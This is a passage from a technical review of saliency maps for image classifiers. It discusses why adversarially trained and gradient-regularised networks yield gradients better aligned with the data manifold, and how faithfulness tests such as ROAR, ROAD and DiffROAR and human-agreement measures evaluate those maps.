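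Bordt and colleagues also asked people which of two saliency maps for the same digit looked more structured, without telling them what the pictures were. In 600 comparisons, people chose the map with more of its length in the tangent space 315 times and the other 143 times. But a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the network, so Bordt and colleagues treat closeness to the manifold as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. They also proved that accuracy alone does not bring gradients close to the manifold, since a classifier can be right on every test image and still have gradients perpendicular to the manifold on nearly half of them.

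### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected the direction of the gradient with the classifier's behaviour. Let u be random noise with variance σ² at each pixel, and let u_off be its part perpendicular to the tangent space. For one of the network's outputs f, they define

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

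A small ρ means that most of the change in the network's output when noise is added comes from the realistic part of that noise. This property, called off-manifold robustness, is relative, so a network can have it and still be easy to fool with realistic changes to its input.

For very small noise, ρ equals ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the share of the squared gradient norm that lies off the manifold. A small input change u moves the output by about g·u, and the average of (g·u)² over the noise is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by the first average cancels σ² and gives ρ. For the weights (1, 5), ρ is 25/26 (about 0.96), and for (1, 0) it is zero. With larger noise, ρ also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

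The equivalence is useful because it turns a question about saliency maps into one about the model's behaviour. But it follows almost directly from the definitions, so it cannot explain why robust training would lower ρ. To explain that, Srinivas and colleagues considered the best classifier that the data allow.

### The ideal classifier, signal and distractor

Suppose that we knew p(x|c), the probability density of images x in each class c, and that all classes were equally common. The ideal, or Bayes optimal, classifier would then assign the probabilities

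P_c(x) = p(x|c) / Σ_k p(x|k)

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ log P_c(x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − Σ_k P_k(x) ∇ log p(x|k)

Each term on the right contains the gradient of a log-density, which points towards more probable images. Diffusion model researchers call this gradient the score, but "diffusion score" is a safer name here because it avoids confusion with a class score.

The densities are zero away from the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues blur them with noise to define them everywhere. For the black pixel, blurring gives every class the same derivative, −x₂/σ². Because the probabilities add up to one, the two terms cancel, and the ideal classifier's output doesn't depend on x₂, as with the weights (1, 0).

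The same cancellation can remove parts of a realistic image from the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves no information about the class, and a distractor, which is everything else. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The distractor adds the same amount to every class's diffusion score, so the ideal classifier's gradient is zero there. Srinivas and colleagues state as a theorem that the ideal classifier's gradients lie on the signal manifold, and they hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie there.

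The cancellation does not follow from their definition of a distractor alone. Suppose the label y is −1 or 1, and the same light falls on an object pixel and a background pixel. The background pixel is x₂ = n, where n is random brightness unrelated to the label, and the object pixel is x₁ = y + n. The background pixel is a distractor by the definition, but the best classifier subtracts it to correct for the light, since x₁ − x₂ = y. The classifier's gradient is therefore as strong on the background as on the object. The theorem holds if the background also varies independently of the object within each class, but in photographs light, shadows and blur often affect both.

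The claim that the ideal gradient is tangent to the manifold also has exceptions. If the images of one class lie on the line x₂ = 0 and those of another on x₂ = 1, with the same spread of x₁, the ideal gradient points straight from one line to the other. It correctly identifies x₂ as the pixel that distinguishes the classes, but a small step along it leads away from the realistic images of either class. The same may be true for photographs of horses and trucks, because few realistic images lie between the two classes.

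The signal can include more than the object itself. A background that usually accompanies a class, like the highway behind the cars, is also part of the signal. Datasets with many varied classes may have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in that case even an ideal classifier's gradient would fail to single out the interesting parts of an image.

### Why an even penalty has an uneven effect

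Gradient regularisation treats all directions alike, so it is not obvious why it should favour realistic ones. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting the penalty:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

A network must have some sensitivity to realistic changes to distinguish the classes. Sensitivity to unrealistic changes is unnecessary, so training can reduce g_off without raising the loss on the training images.

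The two-pixel example shows the difference. Suppose that the right answer is x₁ itself, that x₁² averages 1, and that training minimises

½(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The best w₂ is zero for any positive λ, while the best w₁ is 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.1, w₁ is still 0.83. With λ = 10, it is 0.05, and the classifier barely responds to anything. The same reasoning applies to distractors such as a changing but irrelevant background, which a network can stop reacting to without making its predictions worse.

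In a deep network, the two parts of the gradient depend on the same weights, so training may not be able to shrink one without affecting the other. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the result for deep networks. But their argument implies that as the penalty grows, sensitivity off the manifold should fall first, with little loss of accuracy, and sensitivity on the manifold should fall later, together with accuracy.

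### The tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They trained versions with gradient regularisation, with noisy images, with a penalty on how much noise changes the output, and with adversarial training that limited the Euclidean size of the perturbations, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to get a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then measured how much each ResNet's outputs changed when they made random changes of a fixed size to the image, either within the tangent space or outside it.

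With little or no smoothing, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes on it. As smoothing increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This order matched the prediction and was the same across the training methods, which is good evidence for the argument about penalties.

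The crossing of the two curves is weaker evidence that the gradient lies mostly on the manifold. The tangent space has 128 directions and there are 2,944 outside it, so a random change off the manifold spreads its length over many more directions. At the crossing, small random changes of equal length on and off the manifold move the output equally, but ‖g_off‖² is still 23 times ‖g_on‖², the same ratio as for a gradient with a random direction. A network therefore has to go well beyond the crossing before most of its gradient lies on the manifold.

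To measure how meaningful the gradients looked, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with diffusion scores. A diffusion model contains a denoiser D that estimates the clean version of a noisy image, and the diffusion score at noise level σ is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

They measured the similarity of the two pictures with LPIPS, which compares the responses each picture produces inside AlexNet, an older image classifier, and matches people's judgements of similarity fairly well. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose as smoothing got stronger, then fell once smoothing passed an intermediate strength. This happened with gradient regularisation, training with noisy images and adversarial training.

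The limited results on ImageNet agreed. Similarity rose with robustness in existing adversarially trained networks. Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks with much larger perturbation budgets on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, and both similarity and accuracy eventually declined.

They divide the range into three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but still very sensitive to unrealistic changes. "Bayes-aligned" networks are much less sensitive to those changes and remain accurate, and their gradients look the most meaningful. Excessively robust networks have also become insensitive to realistic changes that distinguish the classes, so they lose accuracy and their maps deteriorate. This fits Margeloiu and colleagues' skin-lesion maps, which became very noisy at large budgets. The experiments can't show that the middle group is actually Bayes-aligned, since nobody knows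 the ideal classifier for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

In a final experiment on the distinction between signal and distractor, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit, as in the BlockMNIST test, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behaviour as well as its saliency map. But the letter was the same in every image apart from its position, which makes it much easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

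### What similarity to a diffusion score measures

Using LPIPS to compare saliency maps with a diffusion model's score is more objective than judging the maps by eye. *Persistent Classification* (2024), which trains networks to have gradients in a subspace estimated from the data, calls visual evidence "often subjective and difficult to quantify". But the diffusion score describes what makes the whole image probable, including the background. By Srinivas and colleagues' theorem, the ideal classifier's gradient should be zero on a distractor such as the background, where the diffusion score is generally not zero. A network whose map marked only the dog in a photograph could therefore do worse on this measure than one whose map marked the whole photograph.

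Edges may account for some of the similarity between robust gradients and diffusion scores. A denoiser applied to a clean photograph tends to remove fine detail, so the difference D(x, σ) − x is probably largest at edges and textures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust gradients also concentrate on edges. Comparing each gradient with the edges of its own photograph, and with the diffusion scores of other photographs, would show how much of the similarity comes from something more specific than edges.

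The main CIFAR-10 comparison has a more serious problem. It adds up the gradients of all ten class scores and compares the total with a diffusion score that isn't specific to any class. Subtracting the average of the ten class scores from each one leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the summed gradient zero. The sum therefore measures the one part of the class scores that has no effect on the classification. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the test with the gradient of the predicted class alone and a diffusion score for that class, and saw no qualitative difference. That version is better, but the gradient of a single class score still includes the irrelevant part.

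### Structure with no bearing on the decision

A two-class example shows how much the irrelevant part can matter. Networks with class scores (x₁, −x₁) and (x₁ + 3x₂, −x₁ + 3x₂) give the same probabilities for every image. But the gradients of their first-class scores are (1, 0) and (1, 3), so the second network's map is brightest at x₂, a pixel that never affects its decision. Summing the gradients over both classes gives (0, 0) for the first network and (0, 6) for the second, where only the irrelevant pixel remains.

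In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why real maps have any structure if training leaves this part free. They proposed that a classifier contains an accidental model of the images themselves. If we define

p(x, c) = exp S_c(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability one, the usual formula for the class probabilities follows. When classes are equally common, the gradient of S_c is then the diffusion score of the network's own implied density for class c. A map would look like the object if this implied density happened to resemble the real one.

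Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by changing the implied density on purpose. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with score matching, which brings the gradient of S_c closer to the data's true diffusion score. It does so without knowing that score, by minimising

Σᵢ ∂²S_c/∂xᵢ² + ½‖∇S_c‖²

averaged over the training images. The second term is a form of gradient regularisation, which may explain why the two methods behave alike. "Anti-score-matching" instead pushes the second derivatives up, to make the implied density worse. Srinivas and Fleuret then generated images by following each network's gradient and recorded how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

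| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern. Those from score matching and gradient regularisation looked clearest, and those from anti-score-matching looked noisiest. Gradient regularisation did better than score matching, the method designed to improve the density, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. The link is not very consistent, though, because seven of the 20 combinations of settings they tried for score matching gave a lower recognition rate than ordinary training.

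Srinivas and Fleuret also removed the pixels that a map ranked least important and measured how much accuracy remained. To compare the maps fairly, they gave the ordinary network images with pixels removed according to each of the four networks' maps. Maps from the networks trained with score matching and gradient regularisation preserved its accuracy better than its own map did, which they count as a success for those maps. But those maps came from other networks, so they probably worked by finding pixels that matter in the images generally. A map can therefore do well on this kind of test by reflecting the data rather than the network it comes from.

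Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining classifiers with gradients of class scores, but recommend gradient-regularised or score-matched networks for people who do so anyway. One could also differentiate a log-probability or the difference between two class scores, since both remove the part that all class scores have in common.

Adversarial training does not solve the problem by itself. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's result as a reason to guide image generation with robust classifiers, because their training loss depends on the gradient. But adding 3x₂ to both class scores leaves the loss unchanged at every image, including the altered ones, so it does not affect the attack. If the shared part of a robust network's class scores also becomes cleaner, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the weights it shares with the rest of the network.

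### Training for aligned gradients

To test whether aligned gradients make a network robust, Ganz and colleagues used a loss that compares the gradient of each class score with a target:

classification loss + λ Σ_c (1 − cos θ_c)

Here θ_c is the angle between the gradient of S_c and its target. The loss does not penalise the gradient's length, and training uses no altered images.

One type of target points from the image x towards a representative r_c of class c, so it equals r_c − x. The representative was one arbitrary training image, the average of the class or the nearest training image in it. Another type comes from diffusion models. By Bayes' rule,

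∇ log P(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

so Ganz and colleagues subtracted the diffusion score for images in general from the one for the class. This removes whatever the classes have in common. It is a better match for an ideal classifier than the diffusion score alone, and would have made a better yardstick for the CIFAR-10 gradients. They estimated both terms at a medium noise level, because with little noise they are almost identical and with a lot of noise the difference no longer depends on the image.

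The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 or a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Under Euclidean attack (%) | Under per-pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
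| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

All the targets made the network far more robust but lowered its accuracy by 12 to 15 points. The diffusion targets came close to adversarial training under the Euclidean attack. With a vision transformer trained from scratch, they gave 61.02 per cent accuracy under that attack, compared with 42.99 for Euclidean adversarial training, and higher accuracy on unaltered images. They also did better than adversarial training on STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. As λ increased, robustness rose and the gradients looked better, although Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients by eye, from the changes that a large attack made to an image.

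They also trained small networks on an example similar to the black pixel, using two-pixel data that all lay on one straight line. The networks classified every test point correctly with or without gradient targets. Under attack, the ordinary network got none right, while the one trained with nearest-image targets got 75.5 per cent right. Its decision boundary no longer ran close alongside the data.

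The success of a single image per class makes it harder to credit meaning for the robustness. A small step towards one arbitrary photograph adds a faint ghost of that photograph to the image, which is hardly a realistic change. But class scores of the form

S_c(x) = −½‖x − r_c‖²

have exactly the gradient r_c − x. A classifier with these scores picks the class whose representative is closest. Expanding the square gives r_c·x − ½‖r_c‖² − ½‖x‖², and the last term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the decision. The differences between class scores are linear in x and have no curvature at all. With a fixed representative for each class, the target therefore pushes the network towards a very smooth classifier, and this alone could make it more robust and less accurate.

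The diffusion targets added about 8 more points under the Euclidean attack, so the content of the target probably matters too. Ganz and colleagues also added these targets to adversarial training. Under the attack used in training, accuracy rose by 0.91 points with the Euclidean budget and by 2.24 points with a per-pixel variant called TRADES. Even adversarially trained networks may therefore react to some unrealistic changes, and better gradient targets may remove some of that sensitivity.

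## Whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model

A saliency map can trace an object closely and still identify the wrong pixels as important to the network. The usual tests of faithfulness replace the highest-ranked pixels with uninformative values, since the network needs a value for every pixel and they can't simply be removed. The tests differ mainly in the replacement values they use and in whether they retrain the network afterwards.

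### Deleting pixels

The simplest deletion test ranks the pixels of each image by their value in the map, replaces the top tenth with a constant such as the average colour, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. It then repeats this with larger shares. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall steeply. The test can also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should have little effect. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that which type of map scores best often depends on the order of removal.

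Deletion tests rely on the assumption that accuracy falls because the image has lost information, but it can also fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues had warned. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

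### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed "remove and retrain", or ROAR. They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images, with lower accuracy indicating a better map. They train five networks for each share of pixels removed.

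They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

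They then compared maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with two pixel rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula for finding edges. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90 per cent of pixels.

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
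| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 |

Ranking pixels by the plain gradient did worse than ranking them at random. However, this ranking used signed values, so a large negative derivative counted as unimportant. Squaring the derivatives, which ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute values used in most saliency maps, made the gradient slightly better than random. Averaging the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image helped far more, but Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

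ROAR assumes that the new network uses the same information as the original. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may not have mattered, or other pixels may carry the same information.

### Filling in the gaps

Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. Suppose that a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole, accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

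I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

where x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask showing which pixels were removed. A fair test would measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. If the holes have a recognisable colour, anyone can work out M from x′. The last term is then zero, and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

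Their alternative, "remove and debias" or ROAD, replaces the removed pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding ones, so that it is hard to tell which pixels were removed. The two removal orders then gave much more consistent results. Rong and colleagues also found that skipping retraining changed the results little and cut the computation by up to 99 per cent. Without retraining, ROAD depends on the filled-in images looking normal enough for the original network to handle.

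### Comparing two networks

These tests work best for comparing several maps of one network, because deleting pixels may affect a robust network and an ordinary one differently, whichever pixels are deleted. Suppose that deleting a random tenth of the pixels lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by 40 points and a robust network's by 5. Deleting the tenth that each network's own map ranks highest lowers accuracy by 60 and 25 points, respectively. Each map then does 20 points better than random deletion, although the ordinary network's map looks better if only the 60 and 25 are compared. Subtracting the effect of random deletion helps here, but not if random deletion has already reduced one network to guessing.

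Retraining avoids this problem, since neither of the original networks has to classify the damaged images. But the test then no longer measures how either network behaves. This affects any study that compares training methods, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which lists faithfulness as one of its three requirements for a trustworthy map.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't require deleting pixels. One replaces all of a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

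Plain gradient maps changed when the model's layers were randomised, as did those of Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and image were in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values were soon unrelated to those in the original map. The outline may have remained visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

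In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network could only guess on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no network or training. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that looked most like the edge detector's output, and those maps had barely changed when the weights were randomised.

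Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. The grainy gradient of an ordinary network passes, so we cannot use the checks to judge whether training for smoother gradients improves saliency maps.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks directly. They tested the assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. Their score, which Gong and colleagues later used, is

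DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k per cent of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k per cent

They retrain a network for each of the two accuracies. A random ranking scores zero on average.

Suppose each image has four pixels. The first is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other three are noise. With k = 25, one retrained network gets only the top-ranked pixel and the other gets only the bottom-ranked one. If the map ranks the first pixel highest, the networks reach 100 and 50 per cent accuracy respectively, so the score is 50 points. If the map ranks it lowest, the score is −50. If the map ranks it second, neither network gets it and the score is zero, but with k = 50 the score rises to 50. It is therefore important to try several values of k.

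Shah and colleagues used four datasets, including ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They averaged five runs for each setting.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | two hidden layers | positive | positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | two hidden layers | no better than random for most k | positive |
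| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40 | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40 | positive |

On the two sets of photographs, the pixels with the largest derivatives in an ordinary network were less informative than those with the smallest. Adversarial training reversed this with both Euclidean and per-pixel budgets, and larger budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets. Results were similar for three other convolutional architectures. At k = 20, these scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 6/255. The results also held for gradients of the loss and for different retraining settings.

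Without retraining, the results were less consistent. The ResNets showed the same pattern, but in the networks with two hidden layers, both ordinary and robust training got positive scores. This is good evidence that the choice of test can change how the training methods compare.

Gong and colleagues' gains on Imagenette were much smaller and almost disappeared with a per-pixel budget of 0.10. That budget is about four times 6/255, so it may have made the network insensitive even to useful changes.

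Robust gradients concentrate on edges, but this does not seem to explain the high scores. A map that simply followed edges would probably score close to zero. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, retrained networks were 65.79 per cent accurate with only the 10 per cent of pixels that the Sobel filter ranked highest, and 65.94 per cent accurate with only the lowest 10 per cent, which gives the filter a DiffROAR score of about −0.2 points. Its score is about 0.5 on their bird photographs and −0.5 on their food photographs.

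### An informative block and an empty one

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network uses in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they did know. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

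Both ordinary and robust networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and setting the null block to zero almost never changed their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

They attribute this to feature leakage. In other images, the digit appears where this image has its null block, so an ordinary network stays sensitive to digit-like changes there. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts. They also considered whether the misplaced gradients could be left over from the random initial weights, as Melamed and colleagues' theory might suggest. On the four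 benchmark datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them, so the initial weights probably do not explain much.

The ordinary maps may not have been wrong, because adding part of a digit to the null block may well change the score. Occlusion also highlighted the null block in ordinary networks, so those networks probably did react to it, although not enough to change the predicted class. But most users of saliency maps want to know which part of the image decided the prediction, and for them the ordinary map is misleading. Adversarial training changed the network so that its map shows this better.

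### Why features leak

Shah and colleagues also analysed a simpler dataset. In one version, each image has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, 1 or −1, and all the others are zero. For very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, earlier work had shown that if ordinary training converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin, which means that even its least certain correct answer is as clear as possible for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues proved that one such classifier has gradients of equal size on all of the first five pixels and zero gradient on the rest. In effect, it computes

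f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The sum always has the right sign, so the classifier can predict the label without depending on which pixel holds it. Its saliency map therefore doesn't show which pixel that is.

The sum is easy to attack, though. If the label is 1 and an attacker can lower every pixel by 0.35, the sum falls to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. To resist this, a network has to ignore small values. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier that, apart from a constant factor, is

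f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], for i from 1 to 5

Each term is zero while xᵢ is between −1/3 and 1/3. Under the same attack, the pixel with the label falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the other four contribute −0.05 each. The total is 0.75, so the prediction is still right. The gradient at the original image is now nonzero only at the pixel with the label.

They trained such networks against attacks of size 0.35, and the maps did highlight only that pixel. But the theory for robust networks is unproven, and the conjecture seems to need correcting for attack sizes close to 0.5. Its formula gives the wrong answer there because the four other pixels together outweigh the one with the label. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2 would fix this without changing which pixel the map highlights. The general explanation therefore still holds: adversarial training teaches the network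 to ignore faint signals where a strong one could appear.

### Objections to retraining tests

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about the network that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but Shah and colleagues reply that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. That defence is reasonable when every network has ordinary training, but it is weaker here because Zhang and Zhu found that robust networks rely less on texture than ordinary ones with the same architecture. A high DiffROAR score therefore shows that a robust network's map finds informative pixels, but not that the network uses them. Srinivas and Fleuret's previous results support this, since maps borrowed from other networks beat a network's own map on a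 pixel-removal test.

Redundancy is also a problem. If every pixel carries the same information about the class, no ranking of the pixels can be better than another. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. This helps when a few features are duplicated, but the information in neighbouring pixels of a photograph overlaps in more complicated ways.

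The most damaging objection to ROAR is that it favours blurry maps, whose high values form large patches, whether or not those patches matter to the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which used a network. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network was 70.99 per cent accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.15 per cent accurate after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. We can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole.

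Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses neither the image nor the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Across unblurred maps from different methods, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels' values differ accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR score level with those of two methods that produce smoother maps.

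This could easily affect comparisons between training methods, because adversarial training often makes maps less grainy. Song and colleagues did not test robust networks, so the size of the effect is unknown. DiffROAR is partly protected because it compares the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels of the same map. If the map is a blurred random pattern, both sets of pixels form similar patches and the score should be about zero. But if the map contains some information about where the object is, blur can make the score much larger. In Hooker and colleagues' results, the squared version of SmoothGrad scores 63.25 − 11.09 ≈ 52 points on ImageNet at k = 10, while the plain gradient of the same ordinary network scores about 1. The low scores of ordinary networks may therefore partly reflect grain rather than a lack of useful information in the gradient.

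Even a positive score does not prove that a map depends on the network. A map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would probably score well on photographs, because people tend to put the object there. Shah and colleagues partly addressed this by including the map of a linear classifier, which is the same for every image. On Fashion-MNIST, only the robust networks beat this baseline for most values of k. BlockMNIST gives stronger evidence, because the digit's position varies at random and we know which block decides the class, but its images are far simpler than photographs.

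### Planted cues

Another way to know what a network uses is to plant a cue in the training images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of a car. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the gradient map fell on that corner 96 per cent of the time, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always did. For a network trained without the square, the brightest point rarely fell there. Even an ordinary network's gradient map can therefore reveal a strong cue in the image.

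Maps can also reveal a cue before it has much effect on accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on different shares of the training images. It ranked 12 segments of the image using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the prediction backwards through the network by fixed rules. When 25 per cent of the images had watermarks, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, though its effect on accuracy was only 3.6 points. As the share rose, its average rank improved only to about 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew to 50 points.

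The results are less consistent when the cue is missing from the test image. On images without the white square, the brightest point of the gradient map still fell on the empty corner 56 per cent of the time, and that of Grad-CAM 92 per cent. But in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without it for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing patch had caused the error.

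None of these three experiments included a network trained for smoother gradients. The effect of such training probably depends on how strong the cue is compared with the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, a white square can change a pixel by almost 1, so an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel, about 0.03, cannot hide it. Adversarial training then does not penalize reliance on the square, and might increase it by making fainter features of the object less dependable. The square might also stand out more because the rest of the map is cleaner. Santurkar and colleagues' classifier of horses and zebras suggests that robust networks can still rely on the background.

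By contrast, an attack with the same budget can erase or even reverse a faint watermark that changes each pixel by 0.02, so the network should learn to stop using it. If the watermark then disappears from the map, the map is correct for the robust network, but an ordinary network trained on the same photographs may still use the watermark.

Training for smoother gradients could also hide a cue that the network still uses. In Shah and colleagues' conjectured classifier, the gradient is zero at an empty pixel, but changing that pixel from 0 to 1 raises the score by 2. If a robust network responds to the white square the same way, its map of an image without the square would show nothing in the corner, even though adding the square would change the prediction. The leakage that makes an ordinary network's map confusing may sometimes expose such a cue. To test this, researchers could train ordinary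 and robust networks on the same planted cue, measure how much each relies on it by adding and removing it, and compare their maps of images with and without it.

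## Agreement with people: object regions, attention maps and ratings

Researchers can also test a saliency map against human judgement, either by comparing it with a box drawn round the object or with the parts of the image that people find useful for recognising it, or by asking people to rate the map. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, noted that the claim that robust networks see more as people do rested mostly on visualisations. Larger comparisons have appeared since, but few vary the network's training.

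### Boxes round the object

The pointing game looks only at the brightest pixel of each map:

pointing score = images whose brightest pixel is inside the object's box / all images

A stricter test keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws a box B round them and compares it with the human box A, using the intersection over union:

IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

A map usually passes if the intersection over union (IoU) of its box and the object's box is more than 0.5. For example, if two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset by 3 pixels along one axis, they share 70 pixels and together cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the map passes. If they are offset by 5 pixels, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, and the map fails, although its brightest pixel may well be inside the object's box.

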